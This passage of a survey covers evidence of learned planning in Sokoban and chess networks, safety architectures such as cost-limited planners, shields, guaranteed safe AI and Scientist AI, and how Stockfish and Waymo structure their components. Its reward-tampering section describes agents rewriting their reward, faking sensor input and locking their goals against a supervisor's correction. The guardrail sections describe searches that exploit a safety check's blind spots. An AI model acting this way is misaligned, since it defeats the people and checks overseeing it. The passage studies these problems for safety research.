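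The researchers then had four of the world's top grandmasters study the puzzles, with parts of AlphaZero's search tree as an explanation, to check that people could understand and apply the concepts. The sample was small, and the players may have learned from the moves in the tree as well as from the concepts. The researchers also looked for a single concept behind each plan, though a plan may combine several.

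### A plan inside a Sokoban network

A network can learn to plan without being given a world model or a search procedure. The best evidence comes from Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a model-free agent called DRC. Its network updates a grid-shaped memory several times before each move, then passes it to an actor and a critic. DRC solved more levels when it had extra time at the start. This suggested that it was planning, but elaborate rules of thumb might have had the same effect.

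Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the agent's plan in its memory. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square of the board. The researchers trained linear probes to predict from these numbers which way the agent would next step onto the square and which way it would next push a box off it. The probes predicted far better from the agent's memory than from the original board.

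Together, the predictions for all the squares traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and some changed when they turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before its first move, the decoded plan became more accurate.

To test whether this plan caused the agent's behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long solution. They edited the memory by adding the probe's vector for "never" along the short route and its vector for the right direction at the start of the long one. An edit succeeded if the agent solved the level the long way. Edits to the network's last layer succeeded in 98.8% of levels with two routes for the agent and 80.6% of levels with two routes for a box. Random vectors of similar size succeeded in only 27.8% and 4.1%. The agent therefore acts on the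 decoded plan, at least in these simple levels.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested similar probes on harder levels. Their probe for box movements was over 90% accurate up to 50 steps ahead. The agent sometimes walked in circles before an irreversible push, and its plan changed 60% faster while it did so. It seems to have learned to take these extra steps to get more time for planning.

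A probe could predict well without having found what causes the agent's actions. The probe for the agent's own direction had an F1 score of 72% (a measure of accuracy that accounts for rare outcomes), but using it to edit the memory produced the intended action in only 7% of cases. Even when the researchers tried every alternative direction and counted any success, the figure was 21%.

### From probes to weights

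A later paper located the plan more precisely. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels in the memory of the same kind of network, where a channel is a grid with one number per square. They found that 59 of them represent future paths. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means that when a box is on that square, the agent will push it right. Editing these channels directly worked better than editing with probes:

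| What the researchers edited | Cases in which the agent took a chosen action |
|---|---|
| Agent's direction, using a probe | 20.7% |
| Agent's direction, using channels | 53.2% |
| Box direction, using a probe | 82.5% |
| Box direction, using channels | 86.3% |
| Next action, using channels | 98.9 to 99.7% |

The probes had done worse because they also used channels that merely tended to be active at the same time. The score for the agent's own path remained low partly because the agent does not use those channels while pushing a box.

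In another test, the researchers repeatedly erased what the path channels had stored from the previous step. The solve rate fell by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels. Erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference.

They could then trace how the weights build a plan. Some weights start a path beside each box and target, and others extend it one square at a time in the channel's direction. If the path runs into a wall, a negative number spreads back along it and erases the last few steps. Where two paths compete for the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other. The 2024 paper had reported, with little confidence, no sign that the network compares several plans at once. It had looked for a separate estimate of each plan's value, which the network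 does not seem to need.

The researchers also used this account to modify the agent. It had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, but after they multiplied its path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40-by-40 level.

The path-extending weights amount to part of a world model, since they represent which square a move leads to, and the numbers in the path channels work somewhat like a critic's values. The agent's training reward includes a penalty of 0.1 per step, but the path channels don't represent a route's length. The agent usually takes the shorter route because it connects to the target first, and the researchers were able to exploit this to make the agent choose the longer one. They describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a learned system that pursues a goal through its own internal reasoning, although in this case the difference between its goal and the reward is harmless.

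### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied Leela's network without the tree search that Leela normally uses to choose moves. This version of the network is a transformer with 109 million weights that stores a separate vector for each of the 64 squares. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that it solves but a weaker network does not. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight, Black's pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate. If the network looks ahead, the square where the rook will land should already affect its choice of the knight move.

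They tested this with activation patching. They ran the network once on the puzzle and once on a slightly altered board, where a different move was best. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the original run and measured how far the probability of the correct move fell.

Patching the square where the player's next move would land, in the tenth layer, lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Apart from the altered square and the one where the first move lands, patching the most influential other square lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, which would reduce 50% to about 37%. The researchers also found a single connection that passes information from the later move's square back to the first move's, and cutting it lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the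 puzzles. A probe could predict the player's next move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% when the same method was applied to an untrained copy of the network.

Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were likely to require look-ahead, so the results don't show how often the network uses it in ordinary games. They also studied only one line of play per position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines, but that its look-ahead varies greatly between positions.

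This complicates the case for inspecting plans, even in an agent that searches. Leela's network guides its search, so some of the planning happens in the network before the search tree exists, and people can't see that part by reading the tree.

### Solutions that the network overrides

Finding a plan inside a network is also not enough to predict what the network will do. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) applied the output layers that choose Leela's moves to the activations after each of its 15 layers, to see which move the network would have chosen at that stage. In thousands of puzzles, the readout from an intermediate layer was correct but the final output was wrong. Almost half of these "forgotten" puzzles ended in checkmate.

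The look-ahead still worked. When the researchers repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests on 8,648 forgotten puzzles, they found the same pattern, and a probe predicted the player's next move with up to 79% accuracy. But the last layers seemed to shift the network towards safer moves. The correct solution usually involved a sacrifice, but the network played a quiet move instead in 68% of cases.

To test this explanation, the researchers edited the activations to make the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats. The edited network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the edit gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The edited network also solved about a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, so the edit may have improved attacking play in general as well as removing an override. The researchers tested these causes in only one network,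 and they don't know exactly how it implements its preference for safety.

Leela's search was much better at finding these solutions. When the researchers ran the search used in training on the forgotten puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to the correct move. The network's critic also gave a higher value to the position after the correct move in 97% of cases. An explicit search can therefore use a good evaluation that the actor alone does not use. It also makes it easier to check how a plan leads to an action, because a line of code turns the visit counts into a move.

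### What a label tells the researcher

When an agent is divided into named parts, researchers know where to start looking. Guei and colleagues could attach a decoder to MuZero's latent states because they knew which numbers represented the predicted future. Vakalis could feed the same actions to a world model and a simulator because the model had a defined input for actions. In the Sokoban network, researchers first had to guess what form a plan might take. They described the weights responsible for planning six years after the first evidence that the network was doing it.

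But a part's name describes what its designers wanted it to do, and researchers still have to find out what it learned. LeWorldModel was designed as a world model but got the effects of actions on Cheetah badly wrong, and the Sokoban agent learned part of a world model even though it was designed to be model-free. One commenter on *Safety Implications of LeCun’s path to machine intelligence* was unsure how much dividing an agent into modules helps with interpretability, and described the case where the part called the world model does what people would call world modelling as the optimistic scenario.

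The Sokoban and chess networks were also unusually easy to study because both store separate numbers for each square of the board. Researchers therefore knew where information about a square was likely to be. This advantage is unrelated to whether an agent is divided into a world model, critic and actor, and researchers would not have it when studying a network that controls a robot from camera images.

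Size is another obstacle. The researchers labelled the Sokoban network's 96 channels by hand and left 21 unexplained, even though the network has only 1.29 million weights. Dreamer 4's shared transformer has 1.6 billion.

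## Whether separate parts make an agent safer

Engineers can use one part of an agent as a safety check without understanding the rest of its network. Before the agent carries out a plan, a program can use the world model to estimate how much damage the plan would do. A separate reward function lets the agent judge its plans by a rule that those plans can't change. Engineers can also try to prove that a part obeys a rule, or leave out the part that acts. These are convincing arguments for separate parts if every part is correct, but learned parts usually contain errors.

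### A cost limit on imagined plans

Safety researchers often give an agent two signals, a reward for doing the task and a cost for doing damage, such as 1 for each collision. The agent has to earn as much reward as it can while keeping its total cost under a limit. In the corridor, a penalty of 0.5 for entering cell 4 was too small to outweigh the reward in cell 5. A strict cost limit would rule out entering cell 4 no matter how large that reward was.

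Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added costs to DreamerV3. Its world model predicts a cost as well as a reward for each imagined step, and a second critic estimates future costs. One version of the agent chooses its actions by search, with a cost check added to each round of the cross-entropy method:

1. The planner draws 500 action sequences of 15 steps each and runs them through the world model.
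2. It adds up the predicted costs of each sequence and scales the total up to a whole episode.
3. If enough sequences stay under the limit, it discards the others and ranks the rest by predicted reward. If too few do, it ranks all of them by cost, lowest first.
4. After six rounds, the agent draws a sequence from the final bell curve and takes its first action.

The formula for scaling up the cost is

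predicted episode cost = (predicted cost over H steps / H) × L

where H is the length of the plan and L is the length of the episode. Huang and colleagues used a limit of 2 for tasks with camera images. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps, a 15-step plan with one certain collision scales up to about 67 and fails. A harmless plan also fails if the model wrongly predicts a cost of 0.002 at every step.

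The limit is above zero because the learned cost model may give a slightly positive number even in a completely safe state, so a limit of zero could rule out every plan. In tasks with direct readings instead of images, Huang and colleagues calculated the cost from the world model's reconstructed readings, which let them set the limit to zero.

They tested the agent in Safety-Gymnasium, where simulated robots reach goals, push boxes or press buttons while avoiding obstacles. On five tasks with camera images, SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier safe agent based on the first Dreamer, with 94.3% lower costs. Two racing tasks show how much reward the agent gives up compared with DreamerV3, which ignores costs:

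| Task | DreamerV3 reward | SafeDreamer reward | DreamerV3 cost | SafeDreamer cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car racing (cost for skidding) | 775.1 | 763.1 | 580.1 | 0.04 |
| FormulaOne (cost for hitting barriers) | 32.2 | 25.3 | 56.36 | 0.43 |

These figures, including the 94.3%, come from a version of SafeDreamer that doesn't search when it acts. It trains an actor in imagination, with a penalty on cost that grows while predicted costs exceed the limit. So the results are good evidence for a separate cost signal, but not for rejecting plans in advance. The versions that search also came close to zero cost. They earned more reward than the trained actor when the obstacles moved, but struggled to find the best way to push a box.

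### How a search gets past its own check

A planner can only avoid dangers that fall within its horizon. Huang and colleagues also tested a planner that used the real simulator as its world model but had no cost critic. It still struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles because it looked only 15 steps ahead, so even a perfect world model is not enough to make an agent safe. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) likewise concludes that accurate predictions don't establish safety, because errors can also enter through the agent's observations, memory, evaluation of outcomes or execution of a plan.

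Search can make even a small error rate in the cost model dangerous. Suppose the search evaluates 500 plans, and 100 of them are dangerous shortcuts with more reward than any safe plan. If the cost model detects 98% of dangerous plans and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. When that happens, the search picks a missed plan because it has more reward than any safe one. This is model exploitation applied to the safety check, and it becomes more likely as the search evaluates more plans.

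Long plans add to the problem because prediction errors compound. *SafeDojo* (2026) describes a method for training robot policies inside a world model that generates video, with separate estimates of reward and cost. The method sometimes freezes the input frames during training to make the model less sensitive to its own imperfect output.

The world model also has to represent hazards. When Huang and colleagues removed the image-reconstruction loss, SafeDreamer failed to reduce its costs. A model can also learn to track hazards without reconstructing images. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) trains a value-equivalent model to predict costs and their long-run values along with rewards.

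Latyshev and colleagues also give their agent a fallback, an actor trained to be safe. The agent follows a plan only if the critics rate the plan's action at least as high for reward as the actor's and no higher for cost. This should keep the agent from following some bad plans, though the check still depends on learned critics.

### Blocking actions with a shield

A shield is a separate program that stops an agent from taking actions that could break a formal rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. An agent opens and closes the inflow valve and learns to save energy. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and each valve setting must last at least three seconds.

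Engineers write these rules in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what must always or eventually happen. They also supply a simplified model of the tank, in which each second up to 1 litre flows out and, if the valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game against the tank, which may respond to each action in any way the model allows. It finds every state from which the controller can follow the rules forever, and the shield blocks any action that might lead outside that set.

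For example, the shield keeps the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, and in the worst case 6 litres flow in while nothing flows out. That would bring a tank at 93 litres to 99, but a tank at 94 could reach 100, which is not allowed. A check on the current water level alone would detect the problem too late.

The shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. In the second case, the agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield blocks an action only if it could lead to a violation in the model. The proof doesn't depend on how the agent learns, so engineers can use the shield with an agent they don't understand.

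The proof depends on the model of the tank. If a faulty pipe delivers 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the level to 102, a case the proof doesn't cover. The written rules also leave out temperature, so the shield would not stop an agent from overheating the water.

### Shields for uncertain environments

When engineers don't know the environment well enough to write a model by hand, they can estimate one from data. Suppose an action causes no accidents in 10 trials. The simplest estimate of its risk is zero, but a 95% confidence interval extends to about 31%. After 1,000 trials without an accident, the interval extends to only about 0.4%.

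*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) builds shields that assume the worst probabilities within such intervals. If the true probabilities lie inside the intervals, every policy the shield allows meets the required level of safety. The paper compares these shields with ones built on the simplest estimates, using two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pacman.

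With small or moderate numbers of samples, the shields built on simple estimates often missed the safety threshold, though their agents earned high rewards. The robust shields met the threshold but their agents earned less reward, and this gap shrank as the number of samples grew. In one version of Pacman, small samples left so much uncertainty that the method could not construct a shield. The safety measurements used only 15 test episodes per run, but they agree with the theory.

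The method still needs some outside knowledge, because no number of accident-free trials can prove that an accident is impossible. It assumes either that the possible transitions are known or that each of them has at least a certain probability.

### Tests under changed conditions

A confidence interval accounts for limited data, but it doesn't help if the environment changes after the data were collected. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Kwon, Lamp and Feng, 2026) tested eight safe learning algorithms on recommending insulin doses and meals for simulated people with diabetes. Policies that stayed within the safety limits for the training patients often violated those limits for new patients, whose bodies responded differently.

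Adding a shield helped without retraining the policies. The shield predicts the patient's blood glucose after each of the policy's most likely actions, and makes actions with dangerous predictions less likely. Its world model adjusts to each patient by combining several learned patterns in proportions that fit the patient's recent history. For two of the stronger algorithms, the shield increased the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13 to 14%.

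The clinical limit for low glucose is 70 mg/dL, but the shield acts on predictions below 80 to allow for errors. If the current level falls below 60, a fixed rule blocks insulin and gives carbohydrates without using the world model. The researchers switched off the predictive check for current levels between 60 and 80 because small errors made it recommend carbohydrates too often. In that range, the policy therefore acts without the predictive check even though glucose may already be low.

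Safety methods that adapt did better in other tests too. In *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025), an adaptive shield combined with another safety method kept safety violations low and rewards high in environments with unfamiliar dynamics, where methods that didn't adapt failed. Either method alone was less effective. In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), agents start with a policy trained under the wrong dynamics and continue learning under the right ones. In a test on real hardware, the agent eventually earned about twice as much reward as its starting policy and stayed within the safety constraint throughout.

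These results are encouraging, but the changes were fairly mild. A new patient may respond more strongly or weakly to insulin, but the dangers are still high and low glucose. None of these methods would detect a danger missing from the cost or the rule.

### An agent that can rewrite its reward

Cost limits and shields depend on the agent not changing how it is scored. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens when an agent's actions can change how it is rewarded. In some versions of Super Mario, for instance, certain sequences of moves trigger a bug that lets the player run any code from inside the game. A capable agent could use this bug to set its own score.

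Suppose the agent is in cell 3 of the corridor and the reward for entering cell 5 is 1. Entering cell 2 now also rewrites the reward function, so that entering cell 1 gives 10 instead of 0. The world model predicts all of this correctly. The agent's choice then depends on which reward function scores its plans:

| Plan | Reward function in force at each step | Present reward function |
|---|---|---|
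| Left, left | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0 |
| Right, right | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 | 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |

An agent that maximises the rewards it will receive goes left. An agent that scores every imagined state with its present reward function goes right, because the rewrite doesn't change the score of any plan. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF (reward function) optimisation and trace the idea to a 2007 paper by Schmidhuber. In symbols, the agent at step k replaces Σ R(S_t; Θ_t) with Σ R(S_t; Θ_k), where S_t is the state at a later step t and Θ stands for the reward function's settings.

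Engineers could also try to lock or encrypt the reward function. Everitt and colleagues don't expect this to work indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. They instead propose removing the agent's reason to tamper with it.

### Correcting an agent that has the wrong goal

Current-RF optimisation can also make an agent resist legitimate changes. Suppose people put the reward in cell 5 by mistake and want the agent to go to cell 1. When the agent enters cell 4, a supervisor will correct the reward function. The agent can prevent this by spending one step in cell 3 to lock its settings.

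If the agent takes the correction into account, it predicts that it would turn around in cell 4 and walk to cell 1, which its present reward function scores at 0. Locking the settings and then walking to cell 5 scores 0.9² × 1 = 0.81, so the agent locks them. The designers can instead have it plan as though it would keep its present goal. Walking straight to cell 5 then scores 0.9, and locking the settings first would only add a step. The agent walks into cell 4, receives the correction and turns around.

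Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference in a grid world where an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function initially favours rocks. Visiting the user switches the reward function to the right settings, but the agent can also change the settings itself.

| How the agent plans | What the best such agent does |
|---|---|
| Maximises the rewards it will receive | Changes the settings so that both objects earn rewards, then collects both |
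| Uses its present reward function and anticipates corrections | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its present reward function and ignores future corrections | Allows the correction and collects diamonds |

An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function also has no reason to protect that function from accidents. Everitt and colleagues also consider agents that treat what people tell them as evidence about the right goal. Such an agent can plan for corrections without resisting them, but it has a reason to gather more evidence, perhaps by forcefully interrogating the user. It can also ignore a valid correction if its designers misjudged how people's instructions relate to what they want.

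### When the reward and the critic are learned

This remedy works only if the agent has a reward function that can score imagined states, and if its plans do not change the function that scores them. For an agent that ignores future corrections, the proof also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and that its score depends only on the state of the world, not on the function's own later settings. The first of these two assumptions could fail if other people can inspect the reward function, because the agent might then change the function to convince them that it will cooperate.

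The assumption about scores can fail when the reward function is learned. Suppose the corridor agent has a reward predictor like DreamerV3's, trained on the rewards the agent has received. While exploring, and without planning to tamper, the agent walks through cell 2 to cell 1 and receives the altered reward of 10. After training on this record, the predictor gives about 10 for cell 1, so the plan to go left scores 9 even under the agent's current reward predictor.

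A critic can cause the same failure even if the original reward function is intact. With a one-step search, the score for going left depends on the critic's value for cell 2. If the critic learned from the altered rewards, that value is 10, and going left scores 0.9 × 10 = 9. To correct this, engineers would have to recalculate the critic's targets with the present reward function. A critic can also lead an agent to avoid correction if it is trained on the agent's actual behaviour, because it learns that entering cell 4 leads to no reward by the old standard. Everitt and colleagues report that earlier analyses suggest this may depend on whether the learning rule uses the action the agent actually takes next or the one with the highest estimated value.

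An agent can also falsify the reward function's input without changing the function itself. In another version of the grid world, the agent can attach pictures of diamonds to its camera. Everitt and colleagues discuss a remedy in which the reward function takes the agent's beliefs about the world as input instead of the camera image. Tracking the diamonds' real positions helps a world model predict future images, because the agent may later clear its camera and see the diamonds again.

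This remedy requires a reward function that interprets the world model's states correctly. Suppose a world model represents 90% confidence that a task is complete as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model represents the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would favour the opposite behaviour. An agent that anticipates this may try to prevent changes to its world model, unless its designers make it ignore such changes. LeCun's fixed cost module has the same problem.

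Everitt and colleagues derive their results from causal diagrams and call tests on practical learning algorithms an important next step. They also leave open how to specify a good reward function. Byrnes's main criticism of LeCun's proposal concerns this problem, and protecting the reward from tampering doesn't solve it.

### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea behind shields to AI systems in general. It defines a guaranteed safe system by three components. A world model describes how the system could affect its surroundings, a safety specification sets which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

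The world model should include every future effect that matters to the specification, but it can leave out the rest. Where effects are uncertain, the model should if possible allow for more outcomes than can really happen. In the water-tank shield, a small example, the simplified tank is the world model, the temporal-logic rules are the specification, and the game-solving algorithm does the verification. The 2026 robust shields come closer to what a learning agent needs, because they estimate the world model from data and still provide a guarantee.

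The method has to scale to models much larger than the five-cell corridor. A model can have as many transition probabilities as the number of states squared, times the number of actions, which is 50 for the corridor and 5 million for a task with 1,000 states and five actions. A camera image of 64 by 64 pixels has 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ possible versions even if every pixel is only black or white. Engineers can group states and verify the simpler model, but they need to know that the grouping keeps every distinction relevant to safety.

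*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build a simpler symbolic model alongside their learned one, so that a verifier can analyse it and the agent can correct it as it learns. The paper cites earlier work that measures the errors that simplification introduces and uses learned models to guarantee safe improvements to a policy. It presents the combined system as a vision for future research.

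Even with better verification, engineers would still have to decide what to write in the specification. They can state precisely that the water in a tank must stay below 100 litres, but not that an AI system must never manipulate anyone. A verifier could prove that a system never manipulates anyone according to a flawed definition of manipulation, and people might then trust the system more than they should. The world model would also have to predict how people respond to what the system tells them, which is much harder than predicting the water level in a tank.

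### Scientist AI

Another proposal is to build a powerful predictor without an actor. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio and colleagues argue that AI companies' current path towards general-purpose agents could lead to a loss of human control. They propose a non-agentic system called Scientist AI, which would help researchers, including AI safety researchers. It could also serve as a guardrail for AI agents. For instance, it might estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause serious harm, and a simple program could block the action if the estimate is too high.

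This requires a stricter separation than a shield or a cost limit does. DreamerV3's world model and actor are separate but still learn from each other. Scientist AI would have to remain a predictor, without goals of its own that influence its answers. Researchers disagree over whether modules stay in their roles, so they can't assume a large network will remain a predictor just because its designers call it one.

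Withholding the actor also protects people only until someone adds one. Assran and colleagues, for instance, controlled robot arms by adding a search to a learned predictor, without training an actor. A predictor that can estimate the results of any action would be at least as useful for building an agent. Its owners would therefore have to control who can use it and for what purpose.

As a guardrail, Scientist AI would face the same selection problem as SafeDreamer's cost model. An agent that searches for high-scoring actions the guardrail accepts will tend to find harmful actions whose risk the guardrail underestimates. KataGo's defeats show that even a very strong evaluator can have weaknesses that an opponent learns to exploit. A guardrail would be more reliable if the agent couldn't query it repeatedly or train against its outputs, and if the guardrail assigned more uncertainty to unfamiliar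 actions.

### What the architecture provides by itself

Some benefits don't require an accurate world model or critic. Engineers can put a shield around a finished policy, change the shield's rules without retraining the policy, and know that the policy's training won't alter those rules. They can also make an agent score its plans with its current reward function, which removes one reason for the agent to tamper with that function, even if it poorly describes what people want. A predictor not connected to an actor or a search can't carry out a plan, although people may still act on its bad advice.

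Whether the agent avoids harm depends on how good each part is. A cost limit works only if the world model predicts the danger and the cost model recognises it. A shield's proof applies only to environments that fit its model, and a protected reward function still contains its designers' mistakes. Engineers can meet these conditions for a water tank because they can write down the rules and the possible flows of water. If an agent learns its world model, reward and critic from the same experience, a single gap in that experience can make all three wrong about the same danger.

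## Which parts stay separate in working systems

Developers tend to merge or delete a separate part once the system seems to work as well without it. The clearest evidence comes from the chess program Stockfish, because its developers publish the games they use to test major changes.

### Stockfish: a learned critic inside a hand-written search

Until 2020, Stockfish's critic was a hand-written formula built from chess concepts that experts chose and tuned with test games. On 6 August 2020 the developers added a neural network that does the same job, as Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains. The network had learned to predict the scores that moderately deep searches gave to millions of positions. It is called an "efficiently updatable neural network" (NNUE) because a typical move changes only part of the calculation.

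Both critics worked with the same search, and users could switch between them with one setting, which made the comparison unusually clean. In 60,000 fast games, the version with the network won 24,193 and lost 8,543. Counting draws as half, it took 63% of the points, a lead of about 93 Elo. In 40,000 longer games, the lead was 89 Elo. According to the project's documentation, Stockfish's *Syzygy tablebases*, the network roughly halves the number of positions the engine can search per second, so better evaluation more than made up for the lost speed.

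*Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger* reports that the first release with the network was about 130 Elo stronger than its predecessor. According to the release notes, the gain came from the network and "associated tuning of the engine as a whole". Engineers could therefore replace the critic alone, but it helped more after they adjusted the other parts.

The old formula stayed in the program, unchanged, for about three more years. According to Stockfish's *Remove classical evaluation*, the developers had thought it might supply useful inputs to the network or the search, but it never did. By then the engine used it only in nearly decided positions, where speed mattered more than accuracy. Deleting it removed about 25% of the code and weakened the engine by about 2 Elo in three tests of 100,000 games each. A clean-up entry in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20230713-0619* (2023)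 shows that the formula was gone by mid-July 2023.

Stockfish 16.1, the first release without it, had a second, smaller network for quick evaluations. The developers have since removed the smaller network. Stockfish 19 uses one network and gains up to 44 Elo over version 18. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260905-0802* (2026) dates Stockfish 19 to 5 September 2026.

People still decide what the network receives as input. Stockfish 18 added inputs for threats, and version 19 dropped the redundant ones and added inputs for pairs of pawns. Some human chess knowledge has therefore moved from the formula into the inputs. A network from Leela, a rival program, rescored the hundreds of billions of positions used to train version 19, so Stockfish's critic is trained on scores from another program's critic.

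Stockfish's search is still hand-written and uses the alpha-beta method, which skips moves that can't affect the decision. If one move guarantees a score of at least +0.3, and the search finds a reply to a second move that brings the score down to −0.5, it can drop the second move without examining the other replies. The method saves the most work when it tries the best moves first. SPEC's *706.stockfish_r*, the description of a processor benchmark based on the engine, also lists advanced move ordering and rules for cutting some branches short and extending others. Stockfish has no actor, and its move ordering does roughly what the policy prior does in AlphaZero.

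Speed is one reason this search suits the network. Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions* says one evaluation takes less than a microsecond, too short for a graphics processor to be efficient with alpha-beta search. Using ordinary processors, Stockfish 18 can search over 500 million positions per second on the most powerful hardware. A larger network might judge each position better but would leave time for far fewer positions. The developers also keep improving the search. The release notes for Stockfish 16 report gains from this, particularly in long analyses, and describe a testing system that can use tens of thousands of processor cores.

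Stockfish can also look up exact results for positions with few pieces. The tables for up to seven pieces take up about 17 terabytes, but according to the documentation, they have a limited effect on general play.

### Waymo: one model in several roles

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, has moved away from using many small modules. Its early cars had separate modules for jobs such as detecting pedestrians and reading traffic lights. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls that design "modular spaghetti" and argues for fewer, larger models.

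Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes its main model, the Waymo Foundation Model. One encoder combines the camera, lidar and radar data. A vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. Both feed a decoder, which predicts what other road users will do and generates a path for the car. Tsui's slides in *ML at Waymo* (2026) also show one decoder producing both driving actions and predictions of other road users. The actor and part of the world model therefore share a network.

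The components of Waymo's model pass learned vectors to each other, and backpropagation can run through the whole model during training. The model also outputs objects, their attributes and the road layout in a format that engineers defined. Waymo uses these structured outputs to check planned paths, run simulations efficiently and score the results.

Waymo adapts the foundation model to three roles: the Driver, the Simulator and the Critic. Each adapted model is too large for everyday use, so Waymo uses it as a teacher for a smaller one. The Critic examines driving that has already happened, in simulation or on the road, and identifies bad behaviour, so it is not a value function. In the simulator, the Driver learns by reinforcement learning with feedback from the Critic, which makes the Critic's role closer to that of a reward function.

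Waymo argues that without a discerning Critic, the Driver risks "grading its own homework". But a Driver and Critic adapted from the same foundation model may well share blind spots. If the original model never learned to recognise a hazard, the Driver might hit it and the Critic might not flag it. KataGo had a similar problem when its only opponent evaluated positions the same way it did.

The simulator may be becoming more independent. In 2025, Waymo said that the same foundation model powered all three roles. Waymo (2026) then introduced a world model built on Genie 3, a general video world model from Google DeepMind, and adapted it to produce camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the car's actions, the road layout or the weather to test, for example, what would have happened if the car had not yielded. Genie 3 was trained on a broad set of videos, so its gaps may differ from those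 of a model trained mainly on driving. Waymo doesn't explain in either post how the new world model and the foundation model now fit together.

The clearest separation is in Waymo's car, where a validation layer checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws. The layer acts as a backstop if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. It resembles a shield but lacks a shield's proof of safety. Waymo describes the layer as AI-based, and it draws on techniques such as reinforcement learning. The shared decoder also produces signals for validation, so a decoder error could affect both the path and the check unless the layer has other information that reveals the mistake.

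### Company claims and road results

Waymo says it tried pure end-to-end systems and rejected them. Srikanth Thirumalai, its vice president of onboard software, told Axios that they "are not able to meet our safety bar" (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). Neither he nor the company's posts give test results for those systems. Axios points out that the standards Waymo recommends favour a company with years of driving data. Jones (2025) writes in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny* that the company's 2025 post followed several deadly incidents involving pets and was partly an attempt to build trust.

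The crash figures are stronger evidence, but they measure the whole service. According to Waymo's June 2026 figures, reported in Antena 3's *Robotaxi a început să circule la Londra*, its cars had 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers in the same areas, over more than 220 million miles. The article also cites an independent study of 50 million of Waymo's miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, and presents it as confirmation. A low crash rate can come from the sensors, the maps or the choice of roads as well as from the validation layer, and nobody has published figures for the same car without that layer.

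A CNN investigation found Waymo cars running red lights and driving into oncoming traffic, according to Ziady (2026) in *Uber and Wayve team up to launch driverless cars in London*. If the validation layer was active on those trips, it failed to prevent these violations.

Wayve, a British company, takes the end-to-end approach. Its president, Erez Dagan, told Auto Express that a single network takes in the sensor data and outputs the driving actions, with no separate layer that makes decisions from a description of the scene. Free Press Journal's *Wayve, Uber Launch London’s 1st Self-Driving Taxis With Human Safety Drivers* (2026) reports the company's claim that the system needs no high-definition maps or hand-coded rules.

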